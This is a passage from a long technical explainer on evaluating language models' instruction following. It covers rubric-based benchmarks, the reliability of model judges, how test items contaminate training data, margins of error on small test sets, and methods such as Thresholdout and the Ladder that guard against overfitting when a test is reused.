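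A method can also agree with people fairly often and still rank models badly. On open questions, choosing the shorter answer agreed with annotators 61.6% of the time, slightly more than the embedding method that HREF uses. Under the embedding method, GPT4All Snoozy, an old model with 13 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1 405B on 90.2% of open questions, although it won only 9.9% of comparisons overall. People seem unlikely to prefer its answers that often. The human-written answers to these questions may be short, which would favour any model that writes briefly.

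Llama 3.1 70B, the judge, had the highest win rate of the 37 models on the private test, at 49.8%. It was one of the strongest open models at the time, so the result may be fair, but it judged its own answers in nine of the 11 categories.

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric splits a request into separate criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or not met. The marks show what is wrong with an answer, whereas a comparison shows only which of two answers is better. If a request asks for a three-sentence explanation of the Moon's phases for a ten-year-old, the criteria might be that the answer explains the phases correctly, has three sentences and uses words a ten-year-old would know. An evaluator can also give some criteria more weight than others.

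*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 Chinese prompts based on more than 200 real-life situations. It labels each requirement as primary or secondary. An answer gets 0.5 points for meeting all the primary requirements and up to another 0.5 for the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it passes if it scores above 0.8. An answer that meets all the primary requirements but misses one of three secondary ones therefore scores 0.83 and passes, while one that misses a primary requirement always fails. If accuracy were a primary requirement of the Moon request, the answer about the Earth's shadow would fail despite having the right number of sentences.

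In most of the newer rubric tests, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta, use 1,645 prompts with criteria written by experts. They divide the prompts into three groups:

- 402 are single requests with at least six instructions each.
- 736 are conversations in which the model must remember instructions from earlier turns. They have nearly eight turns on average.
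- 507 test whether the model obeys a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything.

In one example, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with two trails from the model's previous answer replaced. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote the first draft of its rubric, so nobody had to guess what someone else's request meant. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. They also avoided prompts that tested factual knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

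OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately. GPT-5 had the highest average over the three groups, at 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of the single requests but about 73% of the prompts in each of the other two groups. Single-request tests such as HREF may therefore overstate how well models would do in a long conversation.

The more recent *ComplexIF* builds its rubric-scored tasks from 600 AdvancedIF prompts and takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench. A model trained on either test would have an advantage on ComplexIF, even though its conversations are new.

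*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses far more criteria for each prompt. Its public benchmark, ComplexConstraints, has only 75 prompts but 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. Many of the prompts resemble office work, such as drawing up a schedule under several restrictions. The researchers work at Surge AI, the company that supplied AdvancedIF's writers.

Some criteria cover things the user would want but did not mention. Before writing them, each rubric's writers read several answers and restated the user's intention in their own words. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

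The rubric writers also tested each criterion on the model judge. They marked an answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. These checks exposed some wording problems. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the writer had to define alliteration more narrowly.

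On the ComplexConstraints leaderboard of June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first but passed only 40.4% of the tasks. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a model can meet most of the criteria and still fail most tasks. If a model met each of 20 criteria independently 95.6% of the time, it would meet all 20 in about 40% of tasks. Many of the failed answers may therefore have missed only one or two criteria. How much that matters to a user depends on which criteria were missed, but a badly formatted heading fails a task just as a missing section does.

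Some models rank very differently on ComplexConstraints than on IFBench. Grok 4.20 scored far above Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench, but a beta version of it passed 16.9% of ComplexConstraints tasks, while Opus 4.7 passed 33.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were 75 prompts, and the beta may differ from the version tested on IFBench. Still, the reversal is further evidence that Claude's low IFBench scores come from that test's unusual constraints.

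The choice of prompts can also put particular models at a disadvantage. Mehta and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their prompts using a frontier model's answers. GPT-5.4 passed 4.9% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 38.7%. If the model they used was GPT-5.4, they may have selected the tasks it did worst on.

### How well model judges catch broken constraints

All of these scores depend on the judge noticing when an answer breaks a constraint. He et al. compared o3-mini's verdicts with human ones and found an F1 score of 0.723, close to the 0.73 that Goldstein et al. reported for the judge in LIFT. But a judge can get an F1 score like these and still approve too many answers.

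*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of verdict separately. It collected 842 instructions, including conversations and system prompts, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Programs checked some of the constraints. For the rest, two annotators independently decided whether each answer met each constraint, and a third spot-checked their work and settled disagreements. A new group of people then repeated the task to provide a human baseline for 22 model judges.

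Broken constraints are a better test of a judge than met ones, because about three-quarters of the constraints had been met and a judge that approved everything would have an F1 score of roughly 0.85 on those. The best judge on met constraints, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.909, close to the human baseline of 0.923. On broken constraints, people scored 0.744, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, and the best open model scored 0.531.

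Wen and colleagues also had judges rank several answers to the same instruction. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people. If there were no ties, Gemini would have ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly and people about 88%.

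The gap between model judges and people was widest for constraints on style and on the situation, such as playing a role. The judges did better on numbers and formatting, which a program can often check anyway, and worse on answers from stronger models. Judges newer than Gemini 3 Pro are probably better, but the answers they have to judge have also improved.

Model judges do better with a written list of constraints. Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.572 when it checked constraints one by one and 0.513 when it compared whole answers, and some weaker judges gained more. Repeating the judgment also helps. When Wen and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven attempts by GLM-4.6, an open model, the correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484.

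These results seem to conflict with HREF, in which a Llama model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. When Wen and colleagues asked a closely related model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare whole answers, its rankings correlated with the correct order at only 0.054, barely better than chance. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. In HREF, the answers came from different models and could differ in many ways. In IF-RewardBench, both answers came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed a lot in style or writing quality. A judge may therefore predict which answer people will like but fail to notice which one follows the instructions.

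### Annotators and the person who asked

The agreement studies measure how often a judge agrees with paid annotators, not whether those annotators would agree with the person who made the request. An annotator reading two summaries about the Moon does not know whether the class has already learned about orbits, or whether the teacher wants to read the text aloud or print it, so the teacher might choose differently from all four annotators.

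Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. If the annotators and the judge all chose the answer about the Earth's shadow, the study would record perfect agreement, and a developer who relied on that result would reward the model for giving a wrong answer.

AdvancedIF avoids some of the guesswork about intent because the people who wrote the requests also wrote the criteria. But they were paid to invent requests and didn't need what they asked for, such as a list of hikes. In ComplexConstraints, the intention behind a prompt is an expert's interpretation of it. For example, another person who asked for the same help with their Spanish might be a beginner who had pasted in someone else's summary.

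Chatbot Arena's voters write the requests themselves, so they know what they wanted. But like OpenAI's contractors, they judge the answer before anyone has used it, and some may have no use for it because they only came to try out the models. Dubois and colleagues, who treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as the standard for AlpacaEval to match, acknowledge that Arena voters may pay more attention to surface features than to whether an answer is true.

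## How test material gets into training data and what keeps it out

None of these scoring methods prevents contamination. Most contamination is probably accidental, because test material can get into training data in several ways that developers may not notice.

### Routes of contamination

Test material gets into training data most directly through the published test file, since most benchmarks are on the web and developers train on a large part of the web. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people also copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may therefore still train on a copy. Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for and filter out, but this fails if someone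 copies only the questions. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, mention concerns that tasks from BIG-bench, an older collection with canary strings, ended up in GPT-4's training data.

Test questions can also get into training data through chat logs. People paste them into a chatbot to see how well it does, and the site's owner may later publish the conversations as a dataset. A developer who trains a model on that dataset also trains it on the test questions, often with another model's answers attached.

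Developers also use language models to write training data, and a model that has seen a test may reproduce parts of it. Sometimes developers ask for material like the test on purpose. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions covering IFEval's 25 constraint types. They then gave GPT-4o one example at a time, with a description of an imaginary user, and had it write a new instruction with the same constraint. This produced 29,980 instructions with answers. A model trained on them has practised every type of constraint in IFEval, even if none of them shares a sentence with the test. When the researchers left out this set and their other data written for imaginary users, their 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score after the imitation stage fell from 72.8% to 53.6%.

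Finally, a test can leak while someone is using it. Evaluators scoring a closed model usually have to send even unpublished prompts to its developer's servers. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn of this risk but give no example of a developer training on a private test obtained this way.

### Matching word sequences

The usual way to find leaked test items is to search the training data for the same sequences of words. Lambert and colleagues count a token in a test prompt as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also appears in a training prompt. If more than 50% of the test prompt's tokens match the same training prompt, they count the two prompts as overlapping. They call a training set contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the items in any of their tests, which for IFEval means at least 11 of its 541 prompts.

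Suppose the test contains the request "Summarise this article on the phases of the Moon in three sentences for a ten-year-old", which is 15 tokens if each word counts as one. A training prompt reads "Please summarise this article on the phases of the Moon in five bullet points." The two share a run of ten words, from "summarise" to "in", which is 67% of the test request, so the rule finds an overlap even though the constraints differ. This can be useful for catching maths problems in which someone has changed only the numbers.

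Now suppose the training prompt copies the whole request but has "our Moon" instead of "the Moon". The changed word is the eighth of 15, which leaves only seven matching words on each side. With no shared run of eight words, the match is 0% and the rule misses a nearly perfect copy. One changed word is less likely to hide a copy of a longer prompt, but the rule can miss a thorough paraphrase of any length.

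Even so, Lambert and colleagues found a lot of overlap between public training sets and well-known tests. Some of the largest overlaps were:

| Training set | Test | Test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval (programming) | 70.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
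| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, contained matches for about 374 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. An overlap does not show how the text came to be in both places. LMSYS-Chat-1M also matched 90.3% of Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts for getting a model to break its rules. Researchers had gathered those prompts from the internet, so the chatbot users probably found them in the same places rather than in the test. Either way, a model trained on the conversations has been trained on the matching test prompts.

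The researchers did not find an overlap above 5% for IFEval. But this means little, because a developer can cover all of a test's constraint types without repeating its wording, as the researchers' own 29,980 synthetic instructions show.

Lambert and colleagues dropped any training set that was contaminated with a test in their unseen suite. If a training set was contaminated with a development test, they dropped it only when this did not hurt the model much, and otherwise removed just the matching prompts. The repeated rounds of removal slightly lowered average performance. They may have removed some useful training data, or the earlier scores may have been inflated.

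### Searching by meaning

A paraphrase has a similar meaning to the original, so developers can look for paraphrased test material by comparing embeddings, a method HREF also uses to score some answers. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have similar content. Lambert and colleagues tried this but went back to matching words because they found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. For example, summaries of two articles, one about the Moon's phases and the other about eclipses, would probably have similar embeddings.

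In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by adding a model judge. They searched for soft contamination in the training data that Ai2 published for Olmo 3. They defined an equivalent as any training item from which a model could learn enough to solve the test item, including reworded questions and more general problems with the same solution.

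The researchers embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test item, they took training texts from the most similar 0.1% and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was equivalent to the item. A stronger Gemini model then reviewed the matches it found. On 190 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other, so the true contamination is probably higher than they report.

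Researchers found at least one equivalent in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a test from CodeForces, a programming competition site. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, and the training data contained another function that does the same thing. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent. This suggests that many equivalents are there because programmers often solve the same problems, not because the tests leaked.

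The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. For puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

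To see whether existing filters would have caught the equivalents, the researchers applied several of them to the pairs they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces equivalents removed | MBPP equivalents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
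| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters miss different programs that solve the same problem because they were not designed to find them. An embedding filter would need a carefully chosen threshold. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were copies or equivalents. A filter set there would therefore also remove a good deal of harmless data, and it would miss every equivalent below the threshold. A judge can sort the pairs more accurately, but the embedding step alone took two days on eight high-end processors for a small fraction of one model's training data.

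### What soft contamination does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues then used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. They trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant on copies or equivalents of half of each test, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 for it to imitate. They tested it on the original items from both halves, and on a related test where its score should also rise if it had learned something general.

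| Test | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Equivalents | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
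| | Equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The MuSR equivalents in the table are new stories with some of the clues changed, while the ZebraLogic ones are paraphrases. Heavier rewriting of the ZebraLogic puzzles lowered the score to about 28% on both halves, perhaps because the practice puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test.

Training on half of MuSR raised the model's score by more than 20 points on mysteries it had not seen in either form. Training on texts that were similar but not equivalent to the mysteries hardly changed the score. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the gain carried over to the other half of the test but not to the related test. This makes sense for MuSR, since all its mysteries were generated with the same procedure. Holding out individual mysteries is then no protection, because a model can learn how this kind of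 puzzle works from the rest.

The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker than the evidence that they occurred. For MuSR, the related test was another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. For ZebraLogic, the related test was a set of science questions, and many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles had copies in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

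MBPP is an exception. Training on equivalents of its problems raised the score on HumanEval, the related test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. The score on the unseen half of MBPP rose less, by 7.2 points. Part of that gain may be chance, because the scores before and after training each have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

A second experiment used smaller doses. About 40% of the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given MBPP problem were equivalents of it, so each problem had roughly four equivalents in every 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001). To apply this rate to MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four equivalents of each of 125 mysteries. They then trained three base models on this mixture and compared them with the same models trained on clean data.

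After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries when trained on the contaminated mixture than when trained on the clean one. The gaps for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 were 9.9 and 11.4 points. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes, but the contaminated versions of both Qwen models already scored significantly higher than the clean ones after five.

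The researchers describe this as a natural level of contamination, but they took the rate from MBPP, where every item had an equivalent. They found no equivalents of MuSR's mysteries in Olmo 3's data, yet equivalents made up 5% of the training examples in the experiment. The result therefore indicates what could happen to a test as contaminated as MBPP, and a typical test may be affected less.

### Does this apply to instruction following?

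Spiesberger and colleagues studied only reasoning and coding tests, but their results on filters probably carry over to instruction following. This is because a request for a 200-word letter and a request for a 300-word essay contain the same kind of constraint but need not share any sequence of words. Filters based on wording would also miss practice material like Lambert and colleagues' synthetic instructions.

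The gains on unseen items may also extend to IFEval. Like the MuSR mysteries, its prompts come from a common procedure, which for IFEval is filling in 25 templates. A model trained on some prompts from each template should get better at the rest.

Recalling a particular answer probably helps a model less on an instruction-following test than on MuSR, where each mystery has one culprit. Many different essays can satisfy a word limit, and a model writing a new one has to keep track of its length. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* notes that researchers have studied contamination much less in tests where the model writes out an answer than in multiple-choice tests.

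Spiesberger and colleagues note, as an objection to their own project, that developers may be trying to cover all common tasks in training, in which case users could be well served even if the model does not generalise far. This argument works well for common requests, such as summarising an article. But a person who asks for something unusual depends on the model's ability to generalise beyond its training data, and a test full of familiar constraints would overstate how well the model will do for them.

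### Private tests and withheld prompts

Test makers can keep copies off the web by never publishing the items, as Lyu and colleagues do with HREF. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sensible and the scoring is correct. They also depend on the owner to run the test, which can limit how often developers use it and put teams with little money at a disadvantage.

HREF runs all the models on the benchmark owner's machines, which is not possible with closed models. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a system called TRUCE, in which either a trusted party hosts the model or a secure computing environment brings the model and the test together. Developers of closed models are usually unwilling to hand them over to a trusted party.

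Keeping a test secret also cannot prevent soft contamination from material written independently of it. If MBPP had never been published, programmers would still have written functions that flatten lists, and those functions would be in the training data.

A less strict approach is to build a test from prompts withheld from a public dataset, as Pyatkin and colleagues did for IFBench with prompts from WildChat. A developer who trained on the public part of WildChat would not have had these prompts. But users had already sent them to ChatGPT, so OpenAI received them long before they became part of a test. Since the release of IFBench, anyone can train on them.

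### New constraints and new questions

Holding out constraint types guards against training on older templates, but only until developers train on the new types too. They can generate training data from IFBench's 58 public constraints just as they did from IFEval's 25, and no filter based on wording would detect that data.

LiveBench, from White and colleagues, replaces its questions regularly. It covers six areas, including mathematics and coding, and takes much of its material from recent sources such as competitions and news articles. Each update replaces about one-sixth of the questions on average, so the whole benchmark should turn over in about six months. The researchers wait a month before publishing new questions, which keeps about one-sixth of the test private at any time, but they still have to send the private questions to a closed model to score it.

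In LiveBench's instruction-following section, the model gets a recent article from *The Guardian* and must summarise, simplify or paraphrase it, or write a story based on it. The prompt adds several constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, and the score depends only on whether the response meets them. White and colleagues took the constraints from IFEval, keeping 16 of its 25 types and dropping those they thought unrealistic. A model trained on IFEval's templates has therefore been trained on all of LiveBench's constraint types, even if the article is new. IFBench has the opposite weakness, since its constraints were new but its prompts stay the same.

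Questions in some areas may also be replaced more slowly than the average suggests. White and colleagues describe two updates. The first added 90 reasoning and coding questions, and the second replaced 132 mathematics questions. Neither changed the instruction-following tasks.

A changing test takes work to maintain. White and colleagues planned to run up to 50 models on about 200 questions every month. The *LiveBench* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of test code, warns that an update that introduces a new type of task could break the scoring program. Scores are also hard to compare over time, because the maintainers tend to replace the easiest tasks, so a model's score can fall without the model getting worse. Each release has a fixed set of tasks, as Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes, so researchers can compare models fairly within one release, but its questions become more likely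 to leak as they age.

New questions can also help outsiders detect contamination in a model whose training data they cannot search. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes retro-holdouts, new datasets that researchers build to show how far a public test has influenced training. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a comparison of this kind, in which some models were up to 13% less accurate on a private imitation of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, than on the original. Publication dates can also help detect contamination. White and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse on CodeForces problems published after their training data ended.

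Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions works only if the new questions are as difficult as the old ones. It can also miss soft contamination, because a model that has practised a whole type of question, as in the MuSR experiments, will have inflated scores on both old and new questions of that type. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a related test alongside the main one, and choosing a related test on which the model does much better than chance.

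### Tests in a form that models cannot train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should assume published tests will end up in training data and release them in a form that is useless for training. Their proposal relies on a difference between how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains and how it answers.

In ordinary training on a text, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it by minimising

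−Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The developer must know the tokens to calculate this. When the model answers a prompt, by contrast, it reads the prompt once and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. This store is called the KV cache. To continue from there, the model needs only the cache and one more list of numbers, the state of the prompt's last token just before the final layer.

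A benchmark maker could run each prompt through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache, the last token's state and the plain-text expected answer, but not the prompt. A developer who scraped the file by accident would get the answers without the prompts. The format seems less secure against a developer who wants to train on the test, because they could load the cache as context and train the model to produce the published answer.

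The cache fits only the anchor model, so evaluators would have to translate it for every other model they test. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose calculating the translation from the two models' weights, and cite experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. Translation errors could still accumulate over a long answer, and the method works less well when the models differ in design. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest testing models on both the original and encoded versions of existing benchmarks to see whether the scores match.

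The caches also take up a lot of storage. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, though compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. People can't read the files, which makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues found bugs in six MBPP tasks while preparing their experiments, which they could hardly have done with encoded prompts. Secrecy isn't guaranteed either, because attackers can reconstruct prompts from the caches of some older model designs.

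Instruction-following tests would be especially awkward to publish this way. The format suits single questions with separate answers, and conversations like those in AdvancedIF fit it poorly. To save space, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest dropping the stored numbers for formatting and generic instructions, but the test may depend on that formatting and those instructions. A small translation error might also change an essay's word limit without changing its topic. A program that checks constraints also needs them as input. If the benchmark maker publishes the limit of 487 words so that anyone can score the answers, a developer can train on that constraint without seeing the prompt.

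## What a score on a small, reused test set can show

A test's scores can mislead even if none of its items have leaked. Scores based on few prompts are imprecise, and developers who use the same prompts many times while building a model can end up with a score that is too high.

### Margins of error

Suppose a model passes 240 of a test's 300 prompts, a score of 80%. Another 300 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls, by chance, from the model's average over that whole supply. For a pass-or-fail test,

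SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of prompts passed and *n* is the number of prompts. In the example, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 75.5% to 84.5%.

If two models each scored near 80% on separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.3² + 2.3²) = 3.3 points. The difference would have to be about 6.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

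Evaluators normally test models on the same prompts, so they can make a more precise comparison by comparing results prompt by prompt. Only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails affect the comparison. If the two models' results were unrelated, there would be about 96 such prompts out of 300. But a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the models would differ on only 48 prompts, the standard error of the difference would fall to 2.3 points, and a gap of 4.5 points would be enough to distinguish them. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing results this way can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison. Pairing requires each model's result on every prompt, which readers usually don't have.

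If the true gap were exactly 4.5 points, the paired comparison would miss it about half the time. In an example with continuous scores and no randomness in the model's answers, Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. For pass-or-fail scores near 80% and the same correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1,400 prompts.

Running each prompt several times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which prompts are in the test. In another of Miller's examples, five runs reduce the standard error by about a third, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than 42%.

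Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the standard formula usually gives error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. This matters most for scores on single categories. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a category, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that passes 86% of such prompts in the long run would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

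### Prompts that share a constraint type

The formula also assumes that each prompt gives independent information. But a model that cannot count words reliably will fail most prompts that require an exact word count, so the fifth such prompt adds little information beyond the first four.

Suppose the 300 prompts cover 58 constraint types, the number in IFBench, with one type per prompt. That makes about 5.2 prompts per type. Suppose also that results within a type have a correlation of 0.3. A model with an average of 80% would then pass 86% of the time if it had passed another prompt of the same type, and 56% of the time if it had failed one. For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of

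√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of prompts per type and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the factor is 1.5, so the standard error rises from 2.3 to about 3.5 points. The 300 prompts give about as much information as 133 independent ones.

The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.3, and the effect varies a lot between tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without this correction. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times as large. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

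Evaluators need this correction if the 58 types stand for a wider range of constraints, such as all those users might ask for. If they care only about those 58, the choice of types is not a source of error. Either way, the error bar does not show whether the types resemble what users ask for, because IFBench's types are not a random sample from users' requests.

A score also varies with the choice of model judge, the wording of prompts and the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The standard errors in typical evaluations leave out this variation, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that these standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

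### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model that are all equally good, tests each one and reports the highest score. That score will probably be too high, because the winner is the version with the most luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from luck is about 1.5 standard errors. It keeps growing with more versions, but more and more slowly:

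| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Expected gain on the 300-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.8 points |

Versions scored on the same test have correlated errors, because an easy set of prompts raises all their scores together. If the correlation were 0.5, the gain from testing ten versions would fall to about 2.5 points.

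Real versions differ in quality, so picking the top scorer is usually sensible. The developer can then get an unbiased score by testing the chosen version on new prompts.

Leaderboards have the same bias even if each developer enters only one model, because the top score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied this by repeatedly splitting benchmarks in half at random, ranking models on one half and checking their scores on the other. It also presents a correction based on resampling the tasks, which removed most of the winner's bias in simulations.

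### Adapting to a test's results

Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, so later versions depend on earlier results. This adaptive reuse can produce much larger errors than testing versions that were all fixed in advance. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that when an analyst fixes a list of questions in advance, the amount of data needed to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of their number. When each question can depend on earlier answers, the amount needed can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions if the analyst just uses the average over the data as each answer.

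Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a random label with two equally likely values. They looked for positions in the list where the numbers were slightly correlated with the labels, in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of these positions into one classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The researchers had used those same examples to choose the 500 positions, so the classifier combined many small chance correlations that raised its score.

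Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data:

- The program compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
- If the two are close (within about 4 points in the experiments), the developer sees only the training score.
- Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out score with some random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
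- When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment. In a second experiment, where 20 of the positions did predict the label, the procedure still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the population of interest and that the developer can access them only through the program. Someone who has downloaded a public benchmark can bypass the program. For the theorem to guarantee a 95% chance that the reported scores for ten versions are all within 5 points of the truth, the test also needs about 4 million examples. The method worked with far fewer in the experiments, but the guarantee does not cover a test with 300 prompts.

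### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could climb the leaderboard of a competition that repeatedly scores predictions against hidden labels, without studying the problem. If the labels are yes-or-no, the team submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each sheet it keeps matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote matches them more often still. The false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels.

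A developer who keeps every change that raises a benchmark score, however slightly, is doing something similar without meaning to.

The Ladder limits this by showing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. In one version of the Ladder, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. In the 300-prompt example, a developer whose best score was 80% would keep seeing 80% until a new model scored above 82.3%.

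With a suitable fixed margin, the error in the best score after *k* submissions on *n* test items is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with *k*. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). They assume that the test items are independent draws and, in the simplest version, that each team has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a team has several accounts, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to their number.

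Separate scores for several categories or criteria also weaken this kind of protection, because they give developers more feedback to adapt to. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the amount of data needed can rise exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions. The paper demonstrates this weakness with controlled attacks on four language model benchmarks, but does not establish how often it affects ordinary development.

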